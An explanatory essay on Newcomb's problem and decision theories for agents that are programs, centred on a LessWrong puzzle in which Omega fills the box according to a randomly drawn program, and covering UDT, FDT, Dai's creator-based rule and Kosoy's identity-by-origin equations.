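# Newcomb's problem with a randomly drawn program: should an agent treat its own source code as fixed?

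## Background: Newcomb's problem and agents that are programs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent arrived, a predictor with a very good record put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and wants as much money as possible. M stands for the $1,000,000 and K for the $1,000.

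| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the two options within each column of this table. The predictor has already acted, so the agent is in one column or the other, and in each column taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse with the rest of the world held constant, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

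The argument for taking only one box starts from the predictor's record. Agents that take only one box nearly always get the million, while agents that take both nearly always get just the $1,000. So an agent that expects the record to hold should expect to end up much richer if it takes only one box.

This second argument works even if the predictor is far from perfect. Let r be the probability that the prediction is right, and suppose it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of rM. Two-boxing always yields K, and also yields M when the predictor is wrong, so its expected value is (1 − r)M + K. One-boxing has the higher expected value when (2r − 1)M is greater than K, which with these prizes means that r must exceed 0.5005. With 99 per cent accuracy, as Yudkowsky and Soares calculate in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the expected value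 is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But at r = 0.5, where the prediction has no more to do with the agent than a coin toss, the expected-value argument also favours two-boxing, by $1,000.

Someone who prefers two boxes can accept all of this arithmetic but object that r measures how choices and box contents are correlated, when the relevant question is what would happen if *this* agent, whose box is already full or empty, took the second box too. If the box is full with probability p whatever the agent does, the expected payoffs are pM for taking one box and pM + K for taking both. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether p may be held fixed while the agent considers changing its choice.

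### Four decision theories

Under each of the four theories below, the agent maximises expected utility, which here means expected dollars. The theories differ in how the agent should work out what would happen if it took each action.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent imagines changing its act and everything the act physically causes, while the rest of the world stays the same. Taking a second box cannot remove money from the first, so a CDT agent takes both. A competent predictor can predict this and leave the first box empty, so the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

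Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent asks how much it should expect to have on learning that it had performed the act. Learning that it had taken one box would be excellent news about the contents, so an EDT agent takes one box. (There is an exception for an agent that was already certain it would take both, since it cannot condition on an event to which it gives probability zero.)

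*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced under that name, has the agent treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best result, given that everything computing the function would produce the same output. An accurate predictor's model of the agent computes this function too, so when the agent considers a different act, it also considers a different prediction. An FDT agent therefore takes one box.

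Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the plan that looks best given the beliefs it held before it observed anything, and then carries it out. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor fills the box if the agent's plan is to take only that box, so a UDT agent also takes one box.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and it makes sense to say that if the sum had come out differently, both displays would have been different. Suppose both calculators are also pink. If the owner of the first had bought a green one instead, the second would still be pink. An EDT agent gives weight to both kinds of connection, as long as one thing is evidence for the other. An FDT agent gives weight only to the kind that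 links the two displays, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence.

The smoking lesion is the standard hypothetical case that separates EDT from CDT and FDT. In it, a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. The EDT agent gives up the pleasure of smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The CDT and FDT agents both smoke.

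### A choice as the output of a program

The calculator example leads to a more literal setup of the problem, in which the agent is a program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that first described UDT, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm. The agent can read its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Answering "run S" doesn't settle which Y to return, because the question is what S ought to be.

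In Dai's setting, the world is also a program, and it calls S at certain points. The agent compares two outputs by working out how each would affect the rest of the world program's run. Some effects are direct, because any program that calls S on input X receives whatever S returns. Others are purely logical. If another program S′ always gives the same output as S on the same input, then choosing S's output on X also determines what S′ returns on X, even though neither program calls the other.

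Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is very short in this form. The world program calls S on X once and fills the opaque box if the answer is "one box". It then calls S on X again to find out which boxes the agent takes, and adds up the money. Both calls return the same answer, so the total is $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both". No run ends with $0 or $1,001,000, which eliminates half of the payoff table and, with it, the columns that the dominance argument relied on.

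However, S is deterministic, so it always returns the same output on a given input, and that output is a mathematical fact, as settled as the sum of 6288 and 1048. Suppose S returns "one box" on X. An agent that then asks "what if I took both?" is asking what would be true if a computation had a result that it does not have. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

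The oddity remains under CDT, but in a different place. When the CDT agent imagines taking one box instead of two, it imagines a case in which an infallible predictor made a mistake.

Access to one's own source code makes things worse, because an agent that can read S may be able to work out what it will do before it does it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe two problems this causes. The first is division by zero. If the agent is certain that it will not do B, then B has probability zero, and the expected utility of B, calculated as usual by conditioning on B, is 0/0.

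The second is stranger. An agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0". If this were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever one can prove "if this is provable, it is true", one can prove the thing itself. So the agent, given enough time to search, finds the proof and takes the $5.

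Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even though assuming it false may well lead to a contradiction. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because the mathematician does not yet know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has finished reading its own code may already know what it will return.

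Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject one way around the problem, which is to ask "what if I ran a different program?" A different program can give a different answer without contradiction. But the predictor examined the program the agent actually runs, so the comparison is useful only if the agent also imagines the predictor's model behaving like the substitute program, which is the original impossible supposition again.

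Comparing alternatives is straightforward for someone outside a decision problem, who can put one agent into it, note the winnings, and then try another. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, most of the problem is solved once the world has been divided into an agent and an environment that the agent can be placed into. A programmer deciding what to write is in this position, because they really could write any of the candidate programs. The running program, however, has only one source code, and must somehow make sense of alternatives to an output that the code already determines.

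### Choosing an output and choosing a policy

Dai's original version of UDT, now usually called UDT1, works on one input at a time. On receiving X, the agent considers each possible output Y, estimates how the world programs it cares about would run if S returned Y on X, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", an acknowledged placeholder for a solution to the unsolved problem of reasoning about computations whose results are unknown.

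A UDT1 agent keeps its original probabilities when it sees X, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would discard every possible world that X rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A world drops out of the UDT1 agent's calculation only if nothing in it depends on what S returns for X. A world in which the agent never sees X can therefore still count, for instance because a predictor there has worked out what the agent would have done on seeing X.

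In February 2010 Dai published a correction. An agent that chooses its response to each input separately can fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the forum where these ideas took shape, gives a simple example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should say "$20" both times. But if it sees heads, it may believe that it would say "$20" on tails with probability q, whatever it says now. Saying "$20" is then worth 20q, and saying "$10" is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent says "$10" if q is below one third. By the same reasoning it says "$10" on tails too, so its low estimate of q turns out to be right.

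In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent compares every complete assignment of outputs to inputs and picks the best one before considering which input it received. It then gives the output that this assignment specifies for that input. In the coin example there are four assignments. Saying "$20" on both faces earns $20, saying "$10" on both earns $10, and the two mixed assignments earn nothing. The agent picks the first and says "$20" whichever face it sees.

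Such an assignment of actions to observations is a *policy*. An agent evaluates a policy *ex ante* by calculating its expected value from the beliefs it has before observing anything, averaging over all the situations it might face. CDT and EDT agents instead update on their observations first and then look for the best act given what they have observed.

The two procedures usually agree. They come apart in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only on predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Assume that the predictor is perfect. Ex ante, a policy of taking one box at the sight of two full ones is worth $1,000,000. A policy of taking both at that sight is worth $1,000, because its owner never sees two full boxes. Yet an agent that is looking at two full boxes, and reasons from there,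 finds $1,001,000 on one side and $1,000,000 on the other. CDT and EDT agents both take the two boxes at that point. (The same split appears in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay up on a bet it would gladly have accepted beforehand.)

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason to choose policies. Judged ex ante, an agent that selects a policy cannot do worse than one that updates first, because it can always select the policy that amounts to updating on every observation if that is the best available. The agent that updates first cannot recover the policies it has ruled out.

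The argument is sound if the ex ante score is the one that matters, but some defenders of CDT deny that it is. They hold that a rational agent may wish to bind itself beforehand to taking one box, and may still be right to take both if it has not done so. Demski and Garrabrant raise a more practical worry, that an agent can select a policy in advance only if it can foresee every situation it might meet. That is not much of an obstacle in a puzzle whose whole setup can be described in a paragraph.

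In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal definition of FDT, the agent asks which output would be best on the particular input it has received, as in UDT1. In a footnote, they add that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among whole policies, and that the difference does not affect any of the cases in their paper.

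## The problem: a predictor that draws a program at random

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studies the agent and then fills the box. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game in which the predictor, Omega, instead draws a program at random and fills the box according to what that program does. Omega may draw the player's own program, but only by chance. The post came out of a research project on commitment races, in which each party gains by binding itself before the others do. Its author says that the problem "temporarily confused several smart people", but is not sure that it reveals a flaw in UDT.

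### The game

Omega and the player both take their programs from one pool. The pool contains every program in some fixed programming language that meets four conditions:

- It takes a pair of integers as input.
- It outputs either "take 1 box" or "take 2 boxes".
- It always halts within some fixed, very large number of steps.
- It contains no unreachable code, meaning lines that no input could ever cause it to execute.

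The last two conditions keep the pool finite. A program that must stop in time can run only so many lines, and it can't contain lines that never run. The pool has to be finite because Omega gives every program the same chance of being drawn, which is impossible with infinitely many programs. Let N be the number of programs in the pool. Each program p has its own fixed whole number n(p) from 1 to N.

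The game then goes as follows.

1. Omega draws a program a from the pool. Each program has probability 1/N.
2. Omega runs a on the input (n(a), n(a)).
3. If a outputs "take 1 box", Omega puts M in the opaque box. If a outputs "take 2 boxes", Omega leaves that box empty. The other box holds K, as always.
4. The player's program b, which is also in the pool, receives the pair (n(b), n(a)). Its output determines whether the player gets the opaque box alone or both boxes.

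Program a is the *sampled program* and b is the *player's program*. The sampled program only determines what goes into the opaque box, and only the player's program wins money.

A program gets *equal input* when the two numbers it receives are equal. For b, this happens exactly when a and b are the same program, meaning that they have the same source code. The pool may contain many other programs that behave just as b does, but they have different numbers, so b receives unequal numbers if Omega draws one of them. The sampled program, a, always gets equal input because Omega feeds it its own number twice. Omega is therefore in effect checking how a would respond to learning that it had been drawn.

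On unequal input, b should take both boxes, because Omega decided whether to fill the box based on how a different program responded to equal input, and the second box adds K either way. Only the equal case is difficult, and the post poses two questions about it. The first is what you should output if you are b, your two numbers are equal, and you want as much money as possible. The second is how a programmer who has yet to write b should make it behave on equal input to maximise its expected winnings.

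The running program and its programmer seem to reach different answers, though one would expect them to agree. The program b seems to be in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because Omega has run b's code on the same input that b now has. That suggests taking one box. But the programmer can show with a few lines of algebra that it is better to write a program that takes both.

### Why the programmer should write a two-boxer

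The post compares two candidates for b. Program p1 takes one box on equal input and both boxes otherwise. Program p2 always takes both.

For any sampled program a, let f(a) be the amount Omega puts in the opaque box after running a. This is M if a takes one box on equal input, and 0 if a takes both. Since f(a) does not depend on the player's program b, b wins f(a) + K if it takes both boxes and f(a) if it takes only the opaque box.

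A player running p2 wins f(a) + K whatever program a Omega draws. A player running p1 wins the same amount if a is any program other than p1, because p1 then gets unequal input and takes both boxes. The results differ only if a is p1. In that case the opaque box is full, since p1 takes one box on equal input. A player running p1 takes only that box and wins M, while a player running p2 gets unequal input, takes both boxes and wins M + K.

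So p2 never does worse than p1, and in one draw out of N it does better by K. Its expected advantage is K/N.

This proof relies on the draw being independent of b. It matches the two programs draw by draw and then averages with the same probabilities for both, which is legitimate only if the programmer's choice has no influence on what Omega draws. But the draw does not have to be uniform. If Omega draws each program a with some probability q(a), the advantage of p2 becomes q(p1) × K, which is positive as long as p1 has any chance at all. (If Omega's probabilities shifted with the program submitted, the averages could come out the other way.)

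One commenter suspected that the choice of b has a tiny effect on the box, since b is one of the N programs. The author replied that it has none, because the programmer selects b from the pool and adds nothing to it. Both p1 and p2 are already in the pool, so Omega is equally likely to draw p1 whichever of the two the programmer submits.

The same reasoning shows that no program does better than p2. For any given a, the most a player can win is f(a) + K, and p2 always wins that much. Other programs can equal p2 if they take both boxes on every input they might actually receive as the player's program.

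### A pool of two

K/N is extremely small for the pool the post describes. One commenter complained that the puzzle was about missing out on "an unfathomably small amount of money". Another comment put 1,000/N on the order of 1/10^10^10^10^100 and added that any larger influence on which programs get to choose boxes would matter far more than anything the chosen program does.

However, the proof does not need a large pool. In a third comment, the pool consists of just two programs, p1 and p2, which differ only on equal input. Omega draws each with probability one half.

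| Player's program | Omega draws p1 (opaque box full) | Omega draws p2 (opaque box empty) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | equal input, takes one box: $1,000,000 | unequal input, takes both: $1,000 | $500,500 |
| p2 | unequal input, takes both: $1,001,000 | equal input, takes both: $1,000 | $501,000 |

Here p2 comes out $500 ahead, which is K/2. Its lead would be $100 with ten programs in the pool, including these two, and $1 with a thousand. So the sum was tiny only because of how the problem was formulated. A slight suspicion about how Omega selects its players would also no longer outweigh the result.

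The table also shows how far this game is from Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where nobody ever wins $1,001,000. A programmer who submits p2 in this game wins that amount half the time. From the programmer's point of view, the opaque box is full with probability one half whichever program they submit, as if Omega had tossed a coin. *Cheating Omega*, a post about players who randomise their choices, calls the coin-tossing version "no longer Newcomblike".

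### What the running program compares

Suppose the game has started and the player's program receives equal input. A player running p1 then wins $1,000,000, and a player running p2 wins $1,000, so one-boxing looks better by M − K, or $999,000. This difference is the same for every pool size, so the complaint about minute sums does not apply to the first of the post's two questions.

But the two amounts come from different draws. The $1,000,000 is in the top left of the table, where Omega drew p1, and the $1,000 is in the bottom right, where Omega drew p2. Comparing them given that a = b therefore means changing the sampled program along with the player's program. In the proof, the programmer compares results only within a column, where the sampled program is the same for both candidates.

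If Omega drew the player's own program, p1 earns $999,000 more than p2. If Omega drew the other program, the rest of the table shows that p2 earns $1,000,000 more than p1, because a player running p2 finds the box filled and a player running p1 finds it empty. Each case has probability one half, so p2 earns $500 more on average.

The same thing happens in a pool of any size. Let F be the number of programs in it that take one box on equal input, including p1. Over all N equally likely draws:

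| Player's program | Winnings from the one draw with equal input | Total from the N − 1 draws with unequal input | Average over all N draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | M | (F − 1)M + (N − 1)K | (FM + (N − 1)K)/N |
| p2 | K | FM + (N − 1)K | (FM + NK)/N |

A programmer who switches from p2 to p1 leaves F unchanged. When Omega draws p1, p1 wins a million, but p2 would have won the same million in that draw, where it would count as winnings on unequal input. The switch only moves the million to the winnings on equal input, which are the ones the running program evaluates, and it costs K.

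A commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* described the choice as whether to "optimize through the inner program" or assume that program fixed. An agent that *assumes the sampled program fixed* chooses as if that program's output would stay the same whatever the agent does, as the programmer does when reading down a column. An agent that *optimises through* the sampled program chooses as if that program's output would change along with the agent's own, as the running program does when it compares the two equal-input cells.

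The running program may still be right to compare those two cells. It has received equal input, and the sampled program has the same source code, so it is hard to see how one copy could take one box on equal input while the other took both. But a running p2 that considers taking one box is reasoning about a counterpossible, a hypothetical that is logically impossible, which the programmer never has to do. Another commenter joked that p2 would have to "change logic itself".

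### Trouble with the numbering

Some replies to the post were about its technical setup. The numbering drew the most criticism, some of it sound.

Specifying one program out of N takes a number with roughly log N digits. The pool probably grows exponentially with the limit on running time, so the number could have about as many digits as a program is allowed steps. A commenter observed that, under many ways of encoding the numbers, no program could finish checking whether its two inputs were equal before its time ran out. Since p1 has to make this check, it might not be in the pool.

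Another commenter asked what it means to design b's response to the pair (x, x). If x must be b's own number and the programmer knows x in advance, the programmer has nothing left to choose, because each number belongs to exactly one program. The author answered that the programmer might not know how the numbering works. The commenter replied that the programmer then cannot calculate b's expected winnings, because they depend on how all the other programs respond to their own numbers.

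That reply is right about b's total winnings, but the programmer needs only the difference in payoff between p1 and p2. The unknown responses affect the payoff only through f(a), which is the same for both programs and so cancels out of the difference. As long as p1 is in the pool, p2 beats it by K/N under any numbering.

The numbering is unnecessary, because b only needs to learn from its input whether the sampled program is identical to it. In the comments, the author proposed sending the message "a=b" or "a!=b" instead, with the sampled program always receiving "a=b".

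### The revised version

The same author's later *Lucky Omega Problem* puts this message in a new story. Omega gives a Programmer decision problems, and the Programmer answers each by submitting a program. After about three million problems, the Programmer gets tired and writes a general-purpose Agent that reasons about how to maximise the Programmer's utility. From then on, the Programmer pastes each new problem statement into a string in the Agent's code and submits the code.

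In the newest problem, Omega draws a program from the set of all programs of up to 10^100 commands. It stops any program that is still running after 10^100 steps and treats its output as empty. The player's program receives "YES" or "NO" as an honest answer to whether its source code is the same as the sampled program's. The sampled program receives "YES" regardless. The two then play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. Here only the Programmer gets a payoff, in units of utility:

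| Player's program | Sampled program cooperates | Sampled program does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Does not cooperate | 3 | 1 |

The Agent receives "YES". Should it cooperate?

This is the box problem with smaller prizes. Cooperation by the sampled program adds 2 to the Programmer's payoff whatever the player's program does, just as a full opaque box adds M. Refusal by the player's program adds 1, just as the second box adds K. So the earlier proof applies with M = 2 and K = 1, and the Programmer does best by submitting a program that never cooperates. In a pool of that program and one that cooperates only on "YES", the first averages 2 and the second averages 1.5. The prizes are no longer lopsided, so a reader who leaned towards one box because a million is so much more than a thousand doesn't have that reason here.

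The "YES" or "NO" message solves the numbering problem. A program can read one word almost instantly, and the Programmer doesn't need to know any code numbers to decide how the program should respond.

The story about the tired Programmer answers another complaint. A commenter on the first post asked why b should *want* money, when almost none of the programs in the pool would want anything. The author replied that whoever wrote b made it an agent that pursues money for b. If such a program is sampled, it has the same aim by pure luck. The new version's story specifies that the Agent's aim is the Programmer's utility, whether it runs as the player's program or as the sampled one.

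But the story creates two problems. The Agent knows the rules of the game only because someone pasted them into its code. If it is running as the sampled program, its code was drawn at random and contains the rules only by chance, so it has little reason to believe them. The Agent might also be running as a component of a larger program that runs it and then does the opposite of what it chooses. This second problem would be serious with a uniform draw, because most programs within the size limit are enormous, and those that contain the Agent's code would vastly outnumber the Agent itself.

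*Lucky Omega Problem* addresses these worries with three corrections. First, the programming language gets a function that returns the source code of the program it is in, so the Agent can see what it is part of. Second, Omega's draw strongly favours simple programs instead of being uniform. A program that wraps the Agent in extra code is more complicated than the Agent alone, so Omega is much less likely to draw it, and the Agent can be almost sure that the source code it sees is the whole program. Third, the Programmer writes the Agent as compactly as possible. Otherwise a shorter program might exist that generates the Agent's code and runs it, and the draw would favour that program.

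The statement in the Agent's code includes the bias of the draw and the compactness of the code. The Agent cares about the Programmer's utility only if it is in the problem that its code describes. In any other situation its actions don't affect its utility, so it may as well assume that the description is accurate.

The biased draw doesn't weaken the case for defecting, which depends only on Omega's probabilities staying the same whichever program the Programmer submits. It also makes the stroke of luck in the title less improbable than under a uniform draw, at least for an Agent whose program is short.

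The corrections deliberately leave one uncertainty. When the Agent reads "YES", it cannot tell whether it is the player's program or the sampled program. The sampled program always gets that message, and the player's program almost never does.

### The verdicts

The first post applies three approaches to the running program's choice. The second matches these with named decision theories and adds a fourth approach, which it tentatively attributes to some version of logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT.

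| Approach | What the running program does | *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* | *Lucky Omega Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal precommitment (UDT) | Behaves as the best program in its place would | Take both boxes | Do not cooperate |
| Functional (FDT) | Chooses the output of its own function wherever that function runs | Take one box | Cooperate |
| Anthropic (CDT, unsure which run it is) | Treats itself as almost certainly the sampled program | Take one box | Cooperate |
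| Logical (perhaps a version of logical decision theory) | Chooses for every program that uses the same decision procedure | Not considered | Cooperate |

The author finds the split surprising because the first three approaches usually agree. All three recommend taking only one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. They also agree in counterfactual mugging and in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay afterwards. The author knew of no other decision problem in which universal precommitment conflicts with the other two.

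Every approach, including the three on which the Agent should cooperate, implies that the Programmer would have done better to send a program that always defects.

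## The case for two boxes: act as the program your programmer should have chosen

Every approach agrees about which program the programmer should have sent, so the simplest advice for a running program is to behave as that program would. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* calls this "universal precommitment". The argument is that the best policy sometimes includes an act that looks like a mistake when the time comes, for instance because someone predicted the policy and rewarded it. An agent that wants the best policy would therefore like to bind itself in advance, but it can't foresee every situation in which it will wish it had. So it commits to keeping any commitment that would have been a good idea to make beforehand.

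The agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because committing to one box would have been a good idea. In the random draw, committing to take both boxes on every input would have been a good idea, so the agent takes both, even after learning that Omega drew a program identical to it.

An earlier forum essay, *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, points out that even causal decision theorists would commit to one box if they could do so before the predictor examined them, because the commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box. An AI that can rewrite its own code can easily make such a commitment, and will do so if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. Universal precommitment is an answer for an agent that expects some Newcomb-like problem without knowing its exact form, a case the essay also raises.

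These older commitments helped because a predictor responded to them. In the random draw, nobody responds to the player's program, and the rule recommends two boxes. *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes this as more counterintuitive than the rule's advice in any other problem, and reports somewhat reduced confidence in UDT as a result. On equal input, a program that follows the advice gets $1,000, while a program that takes one box gets $1 million.

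### Would another program have done better?

The best reply to this discomfort is that the two-boxer has given nothing up. Suppose again that the pool has two programs, of which only p1 ever takes one box. The programmer submits p2, Omega draws p2, and the player wins $1,000. With the same draw, p1 would also have found the opaque box empty and won $1,000, so the programmer has no reason to regret submitting p2.

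A programmer who submits p1 and sees Omega draw p1 has reason to regret the choice, because p2 would have won $1,000 more from that draw. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the programmer of a two-boxer has reason for regret instead, because the program collects $1,000 when a one-boxer would have won $1 million.

One commenter who favoured two boxes said the intuition for one box "is cheating a little", because it assumes that a program can increase the number of one-boxers in the pool by being one. The commenter agreed that more one-boxers would be very welcome, but did not think the player's program could add any.

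The argument so far compares programs that the programmer might have submitted. One could object that a running program isn't submitting anything, so it needs a reason to adopt its programmer's point of view. Dai and Kosoy each offer one.

### "Do what my creator would want me to do"

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined Omega asking two people to each design an AI. The AIs first face single-player problems, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Then they play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Each designer receives utility equal to their AI's total score.

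Dai expected that two people playing a single round would both defect, so each designer would also want their AI to defect. But timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, seemed to make two AIs cooperate if each knew that the other was using it. A designer who liked TDT for Newcomb's problem would have to add an exception for this game.

Dai asked what a decision algorithm would look like if it never needed exceptions, and arrived at the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Dai called this exceptionless decision theory. Given an input X, the algorithm returns the output its creator would have listed for X in a giant lookup table, if the creator had had enough time and computing power to write down the best output for every input the algorithm might receive. In counterfactual mugging it pays the $100, because a policy of paying maximised the creator's expected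 utility when the creator was writing the code. In the hidden-code game it defects.

A commenter jokingly suggested "pass the buck" decision theory as a better name, and the criticism is partly fair, because the algorithm is only as good as its creator's reasoning. Another commenter described a creator who follows CDT and starts coding after Omega has made its prediction in a counterfactual mugging. The creator reasons that no code can change the prediction, and so fills in the table with a refusal to pay. Dai accepted that the algorithm would then refuse. The rule therefore needs a separate account of how creators should choose. This gap doesn't matter in the random draw, because all the approaches in *Lucky Omega Problem* give the programmer the same advice.

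The more serious objection was to Dai's assumption that the two designers choose independently. One commenter in the thread compared holding the other player's choice constant to holding the contents of the boxes constant in Newcomb's problem, and said that doing so "presumes the answer". Yudkowsky argued that Dai was already treating the designers as correlated, because predicting that just about any designer will defect means predicting that they reason in similar ways. He added that if the first three meetings between AIs from different planets ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the fourth to do so too, although nothing physical connects them.

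Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him defect without harming his skill at building AIs. In a world of cooperators, this man "would take everyone else's lunch money". Someone replied that the designer had merely been lucky, and that people can't win by giving themselves lesions. Dai conceded that a world full of exceptionless AIs does worse than a world full of TDT AIs, and claimed only that, within any one world, an exceptionless AI does at least as well as a TDT AI if the others can't tell them apart.

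The random draw has the same structure. Players do better in a pool with many programs that take one box on equal input, but in any given pool p2 beats p1. Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker here, though. Two skilled designers thinking about the same game may well reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, but the random draw has no second designer. Omega picks the sampled program at random, so the programmer's choice between p1 and p2 is no evidence about which program Omega picks.

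### The anti-Newcomb problem

Dai's rule specifies whose interests an agent should consult. Vanessa Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* asks how an agent should work out which part of the world it is. A UDT agent, as usually defined, does this by quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own source code. It then treats its decision as affecting every part of the world where that code runs. Kosoy finds this odd from the builder's point of view. The builder knows where the agent is, for instance inside a particular robot, and has no obvious reason to let it treat itself as something else that shares its code.

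In the anti-Newcomb problem, this way of locating oneself loses money. Omega fills the boxes by the usual rule, except that it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever is playing. A UDT player can't distinguish this from the ordinary problem, so it takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The simulated UDT agent also takes one box, so the opaque box is full for every player. A CDT player takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000. A UDT agent that expected this problem would choose to rewrite itself into something else, so UDT is not reflectively consistent. Kosoy takes this as a sign that the usual definition of UDT has a fault, not as an argument for CDT.

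One objection is that Omega can rig a game against any algorithm. A commenter imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run a particular algorithm. Kosoy replied that the outcome in such a world depends on what the agent is, whereas the outcome of a fair test of a decision theory should depend only on what the agent decides. The anti-Newcomb problem is fair in this sense because Omega's simulation is the same for every player, and any player who takes both boxes gets the extra $1,000. The random draw is also fair, at least when it is uniform, because two programs that respond in the same way to equal and unequal input have the same expected winnings even if their code differs.

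A harder version replaces UDT in Omega's simulation with the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be. Kosoy calls it XDT. The possible results are:

| What XDT does in this problem | Opaque box | Winnings of an XDT player | Best that any other player can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy holds that XDT takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. A commenter, Manfred, objected that an XDT agent can see that its decision controls the box, and that a million is more than a thousand. Kosoy answered that the correct algorithm is the one a rational builder would build, meaning that no other algorithm would earn the builder more. XDT meets this standard only if it takes both boxes, because if it took one, its builder could earn $1,000 more by building something else.

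Manfred accepted that definition of correctness but noticed that it selects a fixed point, an algorithm that its builder has no reason to replace. Manfred was looking for the largest payoff. The two criteria pick different rows of the table, and Kosoy's criterion rejects the million-dollar row. Someone who takes both boxes in the random draw because the builder would want it also relies on Kosoy's criterion.

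### Identity by origin

Kosoy's repair is to have the agent define itself by where it came from. A program P, the *precursor*, outputs another program A, the *successor*. The precursor may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent. A third program, U, represents the universe and outputs a number, the utility. The successor receives an input i and must return an output. Its expectations, written E, account for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations it hasn't carried out.

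Ordinary UDT is equation (1):

A(i) = (the f that maximises E[U, given that A(j) = f(j) for every input j]) applied to i

This is UDT1.1 in symbols. Each f assigns an output to every input, and the agent evaluates f by supposing that its own code computes f. The definition of A refers to A itself, so the agent needs quining.

In equation (2), the agent makes the supposition about whatever program P outputs:

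A(i) = (the f that maximises E[U, given that P's output computes f]) applied to i

This removes the quining but not the trouble. Suppose that Omega, in an anti-Newcomb problem, simulates an agent that uses equation (2), and that the player uses it too. While evaluating E, the player may come to suspect that P's output is itself an agent that uses equation (2). It would then treat a supposition about P's output as information about Omega's simulation, and might take one box after all. (If Omega's simulation really does run P, then the problem is the ordinary Newcomb's problem and one box is correct.)

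Equation (3) breaks this link by supposing something more specific about P:

A(i) = (the f that maximises E[U, given that P outputs a lookup table for f]) applied to i

A lookup table only stores answers. If P had output one, that would reveal nothing about how an agent that reasons by these equations behaves, so the agent's estimate of Omega's simulation stays put. But for any sizeable set of inputs the table would be astronomically large, and no real hardware could run it. Equation (4) therefore replaces tables with programs, written π:

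A(i) = (the π that maximises E[U, given that P outputs π]) applied to i

The search in equation (4) can loop forever, because the best π might be a program that carries out the same search. Equation (4′) sets a time limit T, and the agent spends a portion T₁ of it searching. For each candidate π, the agent supposes that P output a program that does nothing for time T₁ and then runs π for the remaining time. The agent then runs the best π it found on its actual input. This search ends, but it is wasteful because the agent ignores its input throughout.

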